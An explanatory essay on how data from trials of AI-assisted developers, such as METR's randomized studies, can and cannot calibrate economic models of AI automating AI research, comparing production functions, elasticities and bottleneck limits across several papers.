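# Using data on AI-assisted researchers to calibrate models of AI replacing researchers

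## What do trials of AI assistance measure, and what do models of AI researchers need?

AI companies use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. Economists and forecasters model this process to estimate how fast AI could improve if the systems took over the research. They need data to calibrate these models, which means choosing numerical settings that fit the real world. Much of the data on AI in research comes from randomized trials, staff surveys and code output records of people who work with AI tools. These sources describe augmentation, in which AI raises the output of a person who still does or checks the task, while the models concern replacement, in which AI does the task without a person.

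Modellers differ on whether to use data on AI-assisted work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) used the productivity gains reported for AI engineers to estimate roughly how strongly AI progress feeds back into itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calibrated a related model without any measurement of assisted work.

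### Three conditions

A person can do a research task, such as making a training script run faster, alone or with AI tools, or an AI system can do it alone. A trial of AI assistance compares the person with AI to the person without it. A model of AI replacing researchers needs a comparison of the AI alone with the person alone, including their costs. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at an equal cost. An AI system that matched a researcher's results but cost a hundred times the researcher's pay would not make the research automatable under this definition.

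METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has produced several kinds of evidence. Its best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), compared programmers with AI to programmers without it. Its capability report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is the current example of a comparison between AI working alone and a skilled person working alone. Evaluators often express this comparison as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes alone half the time.

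Some recent experiments have no unaided condition. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had AI tools and eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Participants were randomly assigned to work with one of two models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8. This speedup compares two assisted conditions, so it doesn't measure the gain over unaided work or how far Fable 5 would have got without a person.

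### Production functions and elasticities

Economists use a production function, a formula that gives output from quantities of inputs, to get from any of these comparisons to a rate of research progress. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses Y = F(K, L), where Y is new knowledge about AI, K is computing power and L is the number of researchers.

Two easily confused kinds of elasticity describe such a function. The elasticity of output with respect to an input is the percentage change in output when that input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become one percent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ percent. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements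 when σ is below 1, meaning that each complement is worth much less without the other. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used records of code output to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which makes them strong complements.

A production function in which σ never changes has the name CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it for AI research, with K as the compute for experiments and L as cognitive labour, human or AI:

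F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

Suppose γ is one half, and one unit of compute and one unit of labour together yield one unit of research. If labour then increases while compute stays fixed, σ determines how much research increases.

| Labour (compute stays at 1) | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
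|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 4.33 | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 30.25 | 10 | 1.98 |
| unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 2 |

With ten percent more labour, the three cases agree to within a fraction of a percent. With a hundred times more, they differ by a factor of 15, and when σ is 0.5, output can't exceed 2 however much labour is added, because compute limits it. So far, assistance has mostly changed effective labour modestly. Replacement could mean thousands of AI researchers in place of a few hundred people, and for increases that large, the output in the table depends mostly on the choice of σ.

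### METR's trial of early 2025

METR's trial is still the clearest example of what a trial of AI assistance measures, although AI tools have improved so much since early 2025 that its results no longer describe current tools. METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues to work on, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

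Becker and colleagues defined the effect as a ratio of average times:

S = (time with AI allowed ÷ time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative S means AI saves time. Over 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so the developers were slower with AI. This corresponds to a coding speedup, g, of 1/1.19, or 0.84, where g is the factor by which AI raises coding output per hour of a person's time. The developers had forecast a time saving of 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

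Earlier trials had found gains, including a 56% speedup in writing a simple web server, but they used artificial tasks that needed little knowledge of an existing project. Becker and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown to how well their developers knew the code and to the size of the projects, and they warn against applying the result to other settings.

Their screen recordings show that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and did not use AI in about 16% of the recorded issues where they could. So the ratio S depends on the quality of the AI's work, the time a person spends handling it, and the person's judgement about when to use it. An AI system working alone would avoid the time spent on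 prompting and waiting, but it would also have no person to reject its bad suggestions.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a later test of the condition missing from the trial, an AI agent working without human help. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 of the trial's issues and passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its results by hand and judged that a maintainer could not have accepted any of them without changes, mostly because of missing tests, poor documentation or untidy code. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a result up to standard, or 26 minutes where the agent had passed the tests. The original human work had taken 1.3 hours on average.

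These figures do not predict the trial's result. A developer who could finish the agent's draft in 42 minutes would save almost half of the 1.3 hours, yet developers with access to the same model took longer than they did without it. Some of the gap may be error, since METR calls the repair times very rough and the sample is tiny. But the studies also measured different things. The agent's score depends on what it can produce unaided and how strictly someone grades it, while the trial's ratio depends on how people work when they have the tool.

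### The follow-up and its selection problem

METR began a second trial in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they do not trust its result. The design was almost the same as the first trial's, but pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates S at −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new recruits (−15% to +9%). These correspond to coding speedups of about 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include zero effect.

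By then many programmers relied on agents, AI tools that carry out a whole task from one instruction, and some declined to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others dropped tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of the tasks in that condition. Timing had also become unreliable, because developers who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited and could not say how long any one task had taken.

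The withheld tasks and the missing developers are the ones for which people expect the most from AI, so the measured speedup is probably too low. METR regards it as a likely lower bound on the true effect for these developers. Suppose that AI cuts time by 6% on the tasks in the study, and that the withheld tasks make up a fifth of all working hours and resemble the one that falls from 20 hours to two. AI would then save about 23% of the time across all the work. The one-fifth share is invented, and nobody knows the real one. METR thinks that the selection affects a minority of developers and tasks.

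The argument assumes that developers can tell where AI will help, but the developers in the first trial expected AI to save them time, and it slowed them down. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) gives the assumption some support. It reanalyzes the follow-up data and finds a 6% speedup over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Selection probably affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore overstate how poorly the early tools performed across all of those developers' work.

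Timing errors, by contrast, have no clear direction. Developers can make AI look slow by counting the hours they spend waiting for an agent, or fast by leaving out the minutes they spend checking on it. Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, in which case the ratio compares times for work of unequal quality.

### What a replacement model asks for

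Even a perfect version of this trial would give one number, the ratio of a person's time with AI to the same person's time without it. Tadepalli's model of replacement needs other quantities. It divides AI research into many tasks, and the automated share, α, is the fraction of them that AI can do without a person. For those tasks, the model also needs the AI's efficiency, which is the task output per unit of compute. Multiplying efficiency by the compute available for running AI gives the supply of AI labour in researcher-equivalents. Whitfill and Wu calculate a similar quantity by counting copies. They divide a laboratory's effective compute for running AI by the compute needed to run one AI researcher, then add the number of human researchers.

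Models of AI researchers also need elasticities. The task elasticity describes how far plentiful output on one research task, such as coding, can make up for scarce output on another, such as deciding what to test. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, within a range from 0 to 0.83. The labour-compute elasticity describes how far more thinking can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu centre their analysis on it, but Tadepalli leaves it out.

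METR's trials measure none of these directly. They record total hours per issue, which do not separate the work that AI completed by itself from the work that a person had to fix. The issues were programming work that the developers had chosen, not a sample of research tasks. The estimates do not include compute, so they cannot be used to calculate efficiency. The number of copies depends on a laboratory's chips, which cannot be inferred from a programmer's editor subscription. The trials also do not measure the elasticities, because they randomised access to AI rather than varying the amount of AI labour against a fixed amount of human labour or compute, as the table above does.

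Suppose one AI tool finishes half of a developer's tasks alone and is useless for the rest, while a second doubles the developer's speed on every task but can't finish any without the developer. If the tasks are equally long, a trial of either tool finds that AI halves the time, so g is 2 in both cases. But the automated share, α, is one half for the first tool and zero for the second. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that still need people limit output, even with unlimited AI input, to (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the people would produce by themselves. With a task elasticity, σ, of 0.5, the first tool could raise output up to fourfold, because the developers would all move to the tasks it cannot do. The second would stay at twofold however many copies there were.

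Tadepalli notes that nobody outside the AI laboratories can observe the automated share, since no complete list of AI research tasks exists. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore infers the growth of the automated share from METR's time horizons and from how long skilled people took on the same tasks. Tadepalli estimates efficiency mainly from the fall in the compute that models need to reach a fixed test score.

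## How can assistance and replacement enter the same production function?

Trials of assisted work measure how much AI speeds up coding, while models of replacement need the share of work that is automated and AI's efficiency at that work. A production function with both kinds of quantity would show how they are related. Demirer and colleagues wrote one for software development, with one term for work that a person does faster with AI and another for work that AI does and a person checks. Tadepalli's function covers only work that AI does without a person. Older models simply convert all AI labour into an equivalent number of human researchers.

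### Direct work and review in one equation

Demirer and colleagues divide software production into six layers: lines of code, files, commits (saved bundles of related changes), pull requests (proposed changes that await review), projects and releases. Each layer above the first combines the output of the layer below with new work, such as checking, coordination and design decisions. They call the work at a layer its effective input, e:

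e = B·h_p + min(a, φ·h_r)

One unit of effective input is what a developer produces in an hour without AI. The symbols mean the following:

- h_p is the time the developer spends producing output directly.
- B is the output from an hour of direct work. It equals 1 without AI.
- a is the amount of output that AI generates at the developer's request.
- h_r is the time the developer spends reviewing that output.
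- φ is the amount of AI output that the developer can review in an hour.

The expression min(a, φ·h_r) takes the smaller of the two quantities. If the AI generates 50 units and the developer has time to review 24, only 24 count, because in this model unreviewed output is worth nothing.

Augmentation means B is above 1. Partial automation means φ is above zero but finite, so AI generates the output and a person must still spend 1/φ hours reviewing each unit. Full automation is the limit as φ goes to infinity, where review takes no time and the second term becomes a, the AI's entire output.

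The tools act on different layers of the equation. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raises B only at the first layer. Agents supervised by a developer generate code and files for review, and raise B for commits and pull requests. Agents that work on a task alone generate everything up to the pull request. Demirer and colleagues label this last case "partial/full automation", although a person still has to review a pull request before it can be merged into the main code. None of the tools acts on projects or releases.

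In this model, a developer uses AI in only one way within a layer. Leaving aside what AI costs, an hour of direct work adds B units and an hour of review adds φ units, so a developer who wants the most output spends every hour on whichever adds more. With B = 2 and φ = 3, eight hours of review yield 24 units, eight hours of direct work yield 16, and an even split yields 20. Economists call this a corner solution. Demirer and colleagues intended this result because programmers typically use a coding tool in one mode at a time.

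They add in a footnote that B and φ would play identical roles if using AI cost nothing, because each would multiply an hour of human effort. This makes a measured speedup hard to interpret. Suppose a developer produces 8 units in an eight-hour day without AI and 24 with it. The threefold gain fits B = 3, and it fits φ = 3 equally well. It also fits full automation on a small scale, in which the AI produces 16 units by itself while the developer produces 8 by hand.

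| Developer's hours | Augmentation (B = 3) | Partial automation (φ = 3) | Full automation (φ unlimited, a = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

A trial that compares days with AI to days without it measures only the first row. The three cases give different outputs when the developer's hours change, and only full automation produces anything when those hours fall to zero. Raising φ from 3 to 300 would make the developer a hundred times more productive, if the AI could generate that much, but output without the developer would still be zero.

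In practice, using AI requires both money to run the model and time for prompting, configuration and review, a distinction Demirer and colleagues make. Because of the time required, a measured speedup doesn't directly give φ. If the developer spends two of the eight hours prompting and setting up, six are left for review, and φ must be 4 to give the same 24 units. The speedup usually doesn't include the money spent, though that amount determines whether replacement would be worthwhile under a definition like that of Cunningham and colleagues, who require equal cost.

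Cost also limits what usage records can show about a, the amount AI generates. Developers who pay for output have no reason to request more than they have time to review, so a stays close to φ·h_r. If a team accepts 24 units a day from its agents, its usage records may look the same whether those agents could produce 25 units a day or 25,000.

### From one layer to the next

A speedup at one layer reaches the finished software only after it has passed through the layers above. Demirer and colleagues join each layer to the one below with a CES function. If y is a layer's output and y₀ is the output of the layer below, then

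y = [w·y₀^ρ + (1 − w)·e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight w sets how much the output of the layer below matters, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and the current layer's work.

A gain shrinks as it passes through each layer, so its effect on finished software depends on where it enters. Suppose, using round numbers rather than estimates, that σ is 0.5 at every layer and that one percent more output from below raises a layer's own output by half a percent. If AI triples the amount of code and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 1.5 for files, 1.2 for commits, 1.09 for pull requests, 1.04 for projects and 1.02 for releases. If a tool instead tripled the number of pull requests directly, the gain would pass through only two more layers, and releases would rise by 20% rather than 2%.

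The gain stays finite even if AI produces unlimited code. Let θ be the percentage by which a layer's output rises when its input from below rises by one percent. In the example, θ is one half. If σ is below 1, unlimited input from below multiplies a layer's output by at most (1 − θ)^(−σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 in the example.

This calculation keeps people's work at the other layers fixed, but developers who no longer write code can spend that time on reviews or releases. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the best reallocation has no closed-form solution in their model. Their calculation therefore suits a period when people keep their old jobs but have new tools, and is too pessimistic once AI frees them to do other work.

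### Automated share and efficiency

Tadepalli's model, with its automated share α, includes that movement of people. On each task, r is the output:

r = ℓ + ν·z for tasks that AI can do

r = ℓ for tasks that it cannot

Here ℓ is the number of researchers on the task, z is the compute that runs AI on it, and ν is the AI's efficiency. In terms of the software model, φ is infinite for a share α of the tasks and zero for the rest. These equations have no B, so they cannot take a coding speedup from a trial as an input.

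A laboratory has L researchers and a fixed stock of compute, Z, which supplies X = ν·Z researcher-equivalents of AI labour. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity σ between 0 and 1, and the laboratory divides its people and compute among them to get as much research as possible. The result, R, which Tadepalli calls research capacity, is

R = [α^(1/σ)·X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ) if α is at most α*

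R = L + X if α is at least α*

where ρ is again (σ − 1)/σ and α* = X/(L + X).

With σ = 0.5, the first line simplifies to R = 1/(α²/X + (1 − α)²/L). The table applies this formula to a laboratory with 100 researchers, which produces 100 units of research without AI.

| Automated share (α) | X = 30 | X = 300 | X = 3,000 | X unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 130 | 171 | 177 | 178 |
| 50% | 130 | 300 | 387 | 400 |
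| 75% | 130 | 400 | 1,231 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 130 | 400 | 2,703 | 10,000 |

In the column for X = 300, research rises until AI can do 75% of the tasks and then levels off. Because the tasks are complementary, an extra worker adds most where there are fewest, so research is highest when labour is spread evenly. When AI can do half the tasks, its 300 researcher-equivalents work on that half and all 100 people work on the other, which leaves the AI's tasks three times better staffed. Research then rises as AI becomes able to do more tasks, because the people have fewer to cover. At 75%, the threshold α*, staffing is equal. At 90%, AI labour spread over all the tasks it can do would be thinner than human labour on the rest, so the laboratory does best if 60 of the 100 researchers go back to tasks that AI can also do. Total research stays at 400, the sum of human and AI labour, because the laboratory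 has gained no new labour.

The rows have limits too. When AI can do half the tasks, raising X from 300 to 3,000 increases research from 300 to 387, and raising X further cannot take it past 400, the same fourfold limit as in the earlier example of a tool that finishes half the tasks alone. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve slowly come to determine the pace of overall progress.

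That limit is twice the factor of 2 from the software model with matching settings (θ = 0.5, σ = 0.5), because researchers move from the automated half of the tasks to the remaining half, doubling the staff there. An organisation that had just adopted AI and still had its staff in their old roles would be closer to 2.

Tadepalli then lets research feed back into AI. Research raises the level of AI technology, and each one percent rise in that level increases efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ percent. Two forces work against the feedback. Improvements get harder to find as technology advances, at a rate β, and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, which the model represents with a number λ of at most 1. With staff and compute fixed, AI progress can keep accelerating only if both of these hold:

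λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first inequality concerns efficiency gains, which Tadepalli likens to population growth among AI researchers. Without them, the number of AI workers stays fixed while the problems get harder. The second requires the human-only share of the work to shrink fast enough that it doesn't hold back the rest. Fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

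### Assistance inside the task model

Augmentation can be added to the task model with one change, although neither Tadepalli nor Demirer and colleagues combine their equations. If AI makes people B times as productive on the tasks it cannot do alone, B·L replaces L in the first line of the formula for R. In the laboratory with 100 researchers, X = 300 and an automated share of one half, B = 1.5 raises research from 300 to 400. With unlimited AI labour, the same B raises research from 400 to 600.

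Assistance remains valuable as replacement advances, but only on the tasks that people still do. Below the threshold α*, nobody works on the tasks that AI can do alone, so a speedup on those tasks drops out of the formula. Suppose a trial finds that AI doubles the speed of coding, and a later AI system does the coding by itself. The doubling then has no effect on R, but R still depends on how much AI helps people with the remaining tasks, such as deciding which experiments to run. METR's trials measured programming, so their estimate may not be the right value of B for a model of partial replacement.

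The production function can also represent partial automation, because a task on which φ is finite is still a human task. Researchers' hours on that task go into review instead of production, and φ replaces B. The automated share should include only tasks that need no review, since counting every task for which AI can write a first draft would overstate it.

### Counting AI as additional researchers

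Many models of AI research do without this detail. Charles Jones's growth model of 1995 treats research effort as a single quantity, to which every researcher contributes some number of units. Eth and Davidson applied this approach to fully automated AI research in 2025. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned it into a simulation. Leaving out constants that only set the units, its equations are

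growth of S per unit of time = R^λ·S^(1−β)

R = L^w·C^(1−w)

L = S

S is the level of AI software, L is cognitive labour and C is compute for experiments, which stays fixed. The weight w is 0.5 in the central case. The function for R is Cobb-Douglas, so the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. The last equation represents replacement, where AI does all the research, so doubling S doubles L.

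Davidson and Houlden count software as twice as good when the same compute can run twice as many copies of the AI. They also convert faster thinking and greater ability into copies, so an improvement that speeds up progress as much as doubling the number of copies counts as one doubling. They estimate that training a model with twice the effective compute is worth two doublings of copies. Small machine learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden describe the assumptions behind such conversions as speculative.

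Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies cognitive labour by 900 but the pace of software progress by only about 15. Because w is 0.5, thinking 30 times faster speeds progress up by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by only 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because λ, set at 0.6 to allow for duplicated work, lowers the exponent to 0.5 × 0.6. The combined speedup of 15 is one of several estimates behind their central figure of 8. So the approach isn't always a pure headcount, since here making researchers 30 times faster speeds progress up more than having 30 times as many.

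Measuring all labour in one unit is practical because the models have few parameters, and records of how software improved as research staff grew can inform the most important of them. Tadepalli's formula also supports the approach in theory. Once the automated share passes α*, research capacity is L + X, the sum of people and researcher-equivalents. Whitfill and Wu's count of AI copies plus human researchers is the same sum. Adding them is correct if AI can do every task, because the distinction between kinds of task then no longer matters.

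Adding AI labour to human labour is accurate only when a laboratory is close to full automation. With 100 researchers and AI labour equivalent to 90,000 more, the threshold α* is 99.9%. If AI could do 99% of the tasks and σ were 0.5, research capacity would be about 84,000, close to the sum of 90,100. At 90% it would be about 9,200, a tenth of the sum, and at 50% it would be 400. Davidson and Houlden assume full automation with no human bottlenecks, so their use of the method is consistent. A modeller who added up researcher-equivalents while people still did a tenth of the tasks could overestimate capacity by a factor of ten.

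Tadepalli also objects that if research effort is a single total, enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. In Tadepalli's example, a model of Jones's type implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same reasoning applies to a large number of copies of a mediocre AI.

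The objection has less force against Davidson and Houlden's starting point, where each AI system is as capable as the person it replaces, than against the rest of their simulation, which converts every later gain in ability into a number of copies. Tadepalli instead proposes that weaker AI cannot do some tasks in any quantity, which is why research in the table stops at 400 when AI can do half the tasks. But Tadepalli concedes that quality and quantity still trade off within each task, so an AI that does a task outstandingly well is equivalent to one that does it adequately at low cost. If choosing research directions is a task that AI can do, a thousand adequate choices can still match an excellent one. Tadepalli considers this more acceptable for a single task than for research as a whole, and notes that it leaves no room for progress driven by AI with better research judgment than any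 person.

Assistance and replacement are also easiest to confuse when human and AI labour are added into a single total. Suppose AI triples the output of 100 researchers across all their work. A modeller could record this as 300 researcher-equivalents and attribute 200 of them to AI. A laboratory with 100 researchers and AI systems that did the work of another 200 without any help would have the same total. If the people left both laboratories, the second would still have 200 researcher-equivalents, while the first would produce nothing.

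### Human judgment as a lasting input

All the replacement models assume that AI can do at least some research tasks without a person. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, instead emphasise AI's role as a tool for augmentation, "not for full automation", and treat human judgment as indispensable for some parts of science. They define judgment as the ability to recognise and weigh what actual and possible states of the world mean, both practically and morally. It includes sensitivity to context, forming hypotheses about causes and drawing analogies.

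In their production function, the number of new ideas is proportional to the existing stock of ideas, the number of scientists and scientific productivity. Productivity is the product of four terms, one each for the stages of generating questions, ideas, designs and tests. AI can raise any of the four, but it enters only as a multiplier on scientists, so with no scientists there are no new ideas, as in the software model when φ is finite. Because the four terms are multiplied, tripling productivity at one stage triples it overall, so the function predicts larger gains from assistance than the software model does.

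The same chapter describes a second model, which superficially resembles Tadepalli's but has a scientist do every task. Science consists of a range of tasks, and advances in AI increase the number on which it is useful. Scientists who are experts in using AI take over these additional tasks from ordinary scientists. The gain from better AI grows with the share of experts in the workforce. The scarce input is trained people, whereas in Tadepalli's model it is compute multiplied by efficiency. A rise in the share of tasks on which scientists use AI is therefore not, by itself, evidence that α has risen.

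Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgment across the full range of scientific tasks will remain hard for AI for about ten years, but they accept that AI may replace scientists altogether on some tasks. In partial support, they cite research by Cavalli, who found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after the arrival of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The new staff checked and interpreted its predictions. Partial automation with a finite φ would produce this result, because when predictions are easier to make, there are more of them to review. However, the finding is about a tool that could not check its own results in the physical world, and a later system might need less checking.

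The argument is weaker for machine learning. Agrawal and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers can test a design by running code, which allows thousands of experiments a day. They still leave the final validation to people, who must establish that a model's performance is a real advance and not the result of overfitting. An overfitted model matches its training data too closely to work on new data. But tests on new data can catch much overfitting, and AI can run those tests too. Agrawal and colleagues also leave it to people to decide which problems matter, and this is harder to turn into a test. Demirer and colleagues make a similar point about software design, where AI can propose many features and a person has to choose among them.

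People could remain indispensable in this sense and still limit research very little. Tadepalli also assumes some tasks always need a person, but progress in the model can accelerate without end because the share of tasks that only people can do can keep shrinking. With a task elasticity of 0.5, research is limited to 100 times what people could produce alone if they still do 10% of the tasks, and to 10,000 times if they do 1%.

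## Which elasticity does each kind of evidence bear on?

When AI can do half the tasks, Tadepalli's limit on research output is four times what people could produce by themselves, assuming a task elasticity of 0.5. At 0.83, the limit would be about 60 times. Modellers therefore need good evidence on elasticities, but they can easily use evidence on the wrong one because economists write σ for all of them. AI research involves at least three: the task elasticity, the labour-compute elasticity, and the same-task elasticity, which describes how easily AI work can replace human work on one task, such as writing a training script.

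The three can differ within one laboratory. For example, AI might write scripts as well as any engineer, while faster coding adds little because the laboratory has no good ideas to test.

| Elasticity | Usual assumption when AI assists people | Usual assumption when AI replaces people | What could inform it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-task | Low, since a person's time stays necessary | Infinite | Output on one task as AI work and human hours vary separately |
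| Task | 1 or below | 0.5 to 0.67 | Finished research when only one task speeds up |
| Labour-compute | None, since compute stays fixed | 1, or a range on both sides of 1 | Research output, or laboratories' purchases, as labour and compute vary separately |

### AI and people on the same task

Tadepalli adds human and AI labour together on each automated task, and Whitfill and Wu add them together for research as a whole. In both models, AI can therefore replace people at a constant rate, however much AI a laboratory uses.

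Comparing AI alone with a person alone gives the rate at which one can replace the other, but the elasticity depends on whether that rate changes with the mix of the two. Suppose the first AI agent saves a researcher an hour a day. The elasticity is very high if the tenth agent also saves an hour, and low if the tenth saves nothing because the researcher has no time left to check its work. Trials that only compare work with and without AI access can't distinguish these cases.

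AI and people can also be perfect substitutes on every automated task and still be complements overall. This happens in Tadepalli's model below the threshold α*, where people and AI work on different tasks and the task elasticity applies. So a low elasticity estimate from whole projects, such as the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues got from GitHub records, doesn't by itself show that AI is a poor substitute for people within a task.

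### Where the task elasticity of 0.61 comes from

Tadepalli acknowledges that nobody has estimated how far AI labour can substitute for human researchers across research tasks. The baseline of 0.61 comes from *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), the research group Epoch AI's model of AI automation in the world economy. *GATE* uses an elasticity between all the kinds of work that people do, taken from a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues. The review combined many estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States and found long-run values from 0.45 to 0.87.

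Erdil and colleagues converted both ends of this range into ρ, which is (σ − 1)/σ, and averaged them to get about −0.65, or an elasticity of 0.61. (The exact average is −0.69, which gives 0.59.) They then set a loose range for ρ from −5 to −0.2, or elasticities from 0.17 to 0.83.

The number therefore began as the elasticity between capital and labour in one country. It was then used as the elasticity between work tasks in the world economy, and later between tasks in AI research, without data on either. GATE's growth forecasts also do little to test the number. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the default value produces a massive acceleration in growth within five years, and much stronger bottlenecks usually don't prevent it. Epoch AI considers the default forecast, which includes 23% growth in 2027, extremely unlikely.

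Tadepalli's main conclusion doesn't depend much on the task elasticity. Learning its exact value would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress can keep accelerating with staff and compute fixed. The elasticity affects only the condition on how fast the human-only share of tasks shrinks, and Tadepalli's central estimate satisfies that condition by a factor of 3.45. The elasticity matters much more for estimating how much research a laboratory would produce while people still do part of the work.

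### Jones's model of bottlenecks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) offers evidence closer to research. (He is not the Charles Jones of the 1995 growth model.) His model applies to any field, from software to cancer drugs. Its three main quantities are the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks between tasks. The bottleneck parameter is the same ρ as above, so a value of −1 means a task elasticity of 0.5.

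A laboratory in this model has a fixed budget, and uses a machine for a task only if it produces at least as much per dollar as a person would. Suppose machines then become infinitely productive at everything they do. Research speeds up by a factor of

[h·(1 − s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

where s is the share of the budget that went to machines beforehand, and h is the fraction of the tasks people used to do that they still have to do. Jones sets s at one third, because official statistics put labour at about two thirds of research spending. With a task elasticity of 0.5, the limits are as follows.

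| Human tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 90% | 225 |

In the first row, machines get better only at tasks they already did. A tenfold speedup is impossible until AI takes over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however well it does its tasks. The maximum speedups are lower if AI can't improve some of the machines, such as microscopes or particle accelerators. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks and takes over no human ones, the maximum speedup falls from 2.25 times to 1.44 times.

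These limits assume that the laboratory moves the money it saves to the remaining tasks. If it kept its spending on people unchanged, the 2.25 in the first row would be 1.5. In trials of assistance, people stay in their existing jobs, so the results would be closer to 1.5 even if Jones's elasticity were right.

Jones relies mainly on his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor for the elasticity. They studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found bottlenecks in every one, with a median ρ of about −1. But the study used differences between team members, not between tasks or machines, so it informs the task elasticity only if a weak team member holds back a project in the same way as a slow task.

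Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. This is evidence against a high elasticity, but it doesn't show how low the elasticity is. Suppose calculation was a tenth of the work and became a billion times faster. Output would rise about eightfold with an elasticity of 1, 1.8-fold with 0.83 and 1.2-fold with 0.5. Nobody measures progress in economics well enough to tell the last two apart.

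Jones suggests that researchers use AI benchmarks to measure all three quantities for a particular field. PaperBench, for example, splits the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 separately gradable tasks. In 2025 the best AI system succeeded at 21% of them, which gives a rough automated share for replication. To estimate the elasticity, an experimenter would also have to vary the effort on individual tasks and observe how the finished replication changes. METR's trials of programmers estimated AI's effect on single coding issues, so they could not show how much faster coding helps a larger project.

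### Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of the labour-compute elasticity at leading AI companies. They inferred it from how much more compute per researcher the companies bought as researchers became more expensive relative to compute:

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

K is the compute used for research, H is the number of staff, w is their average wage and r is the price of compute. In a regression of ln(K/H) on ln(w/r), the slope is σ.

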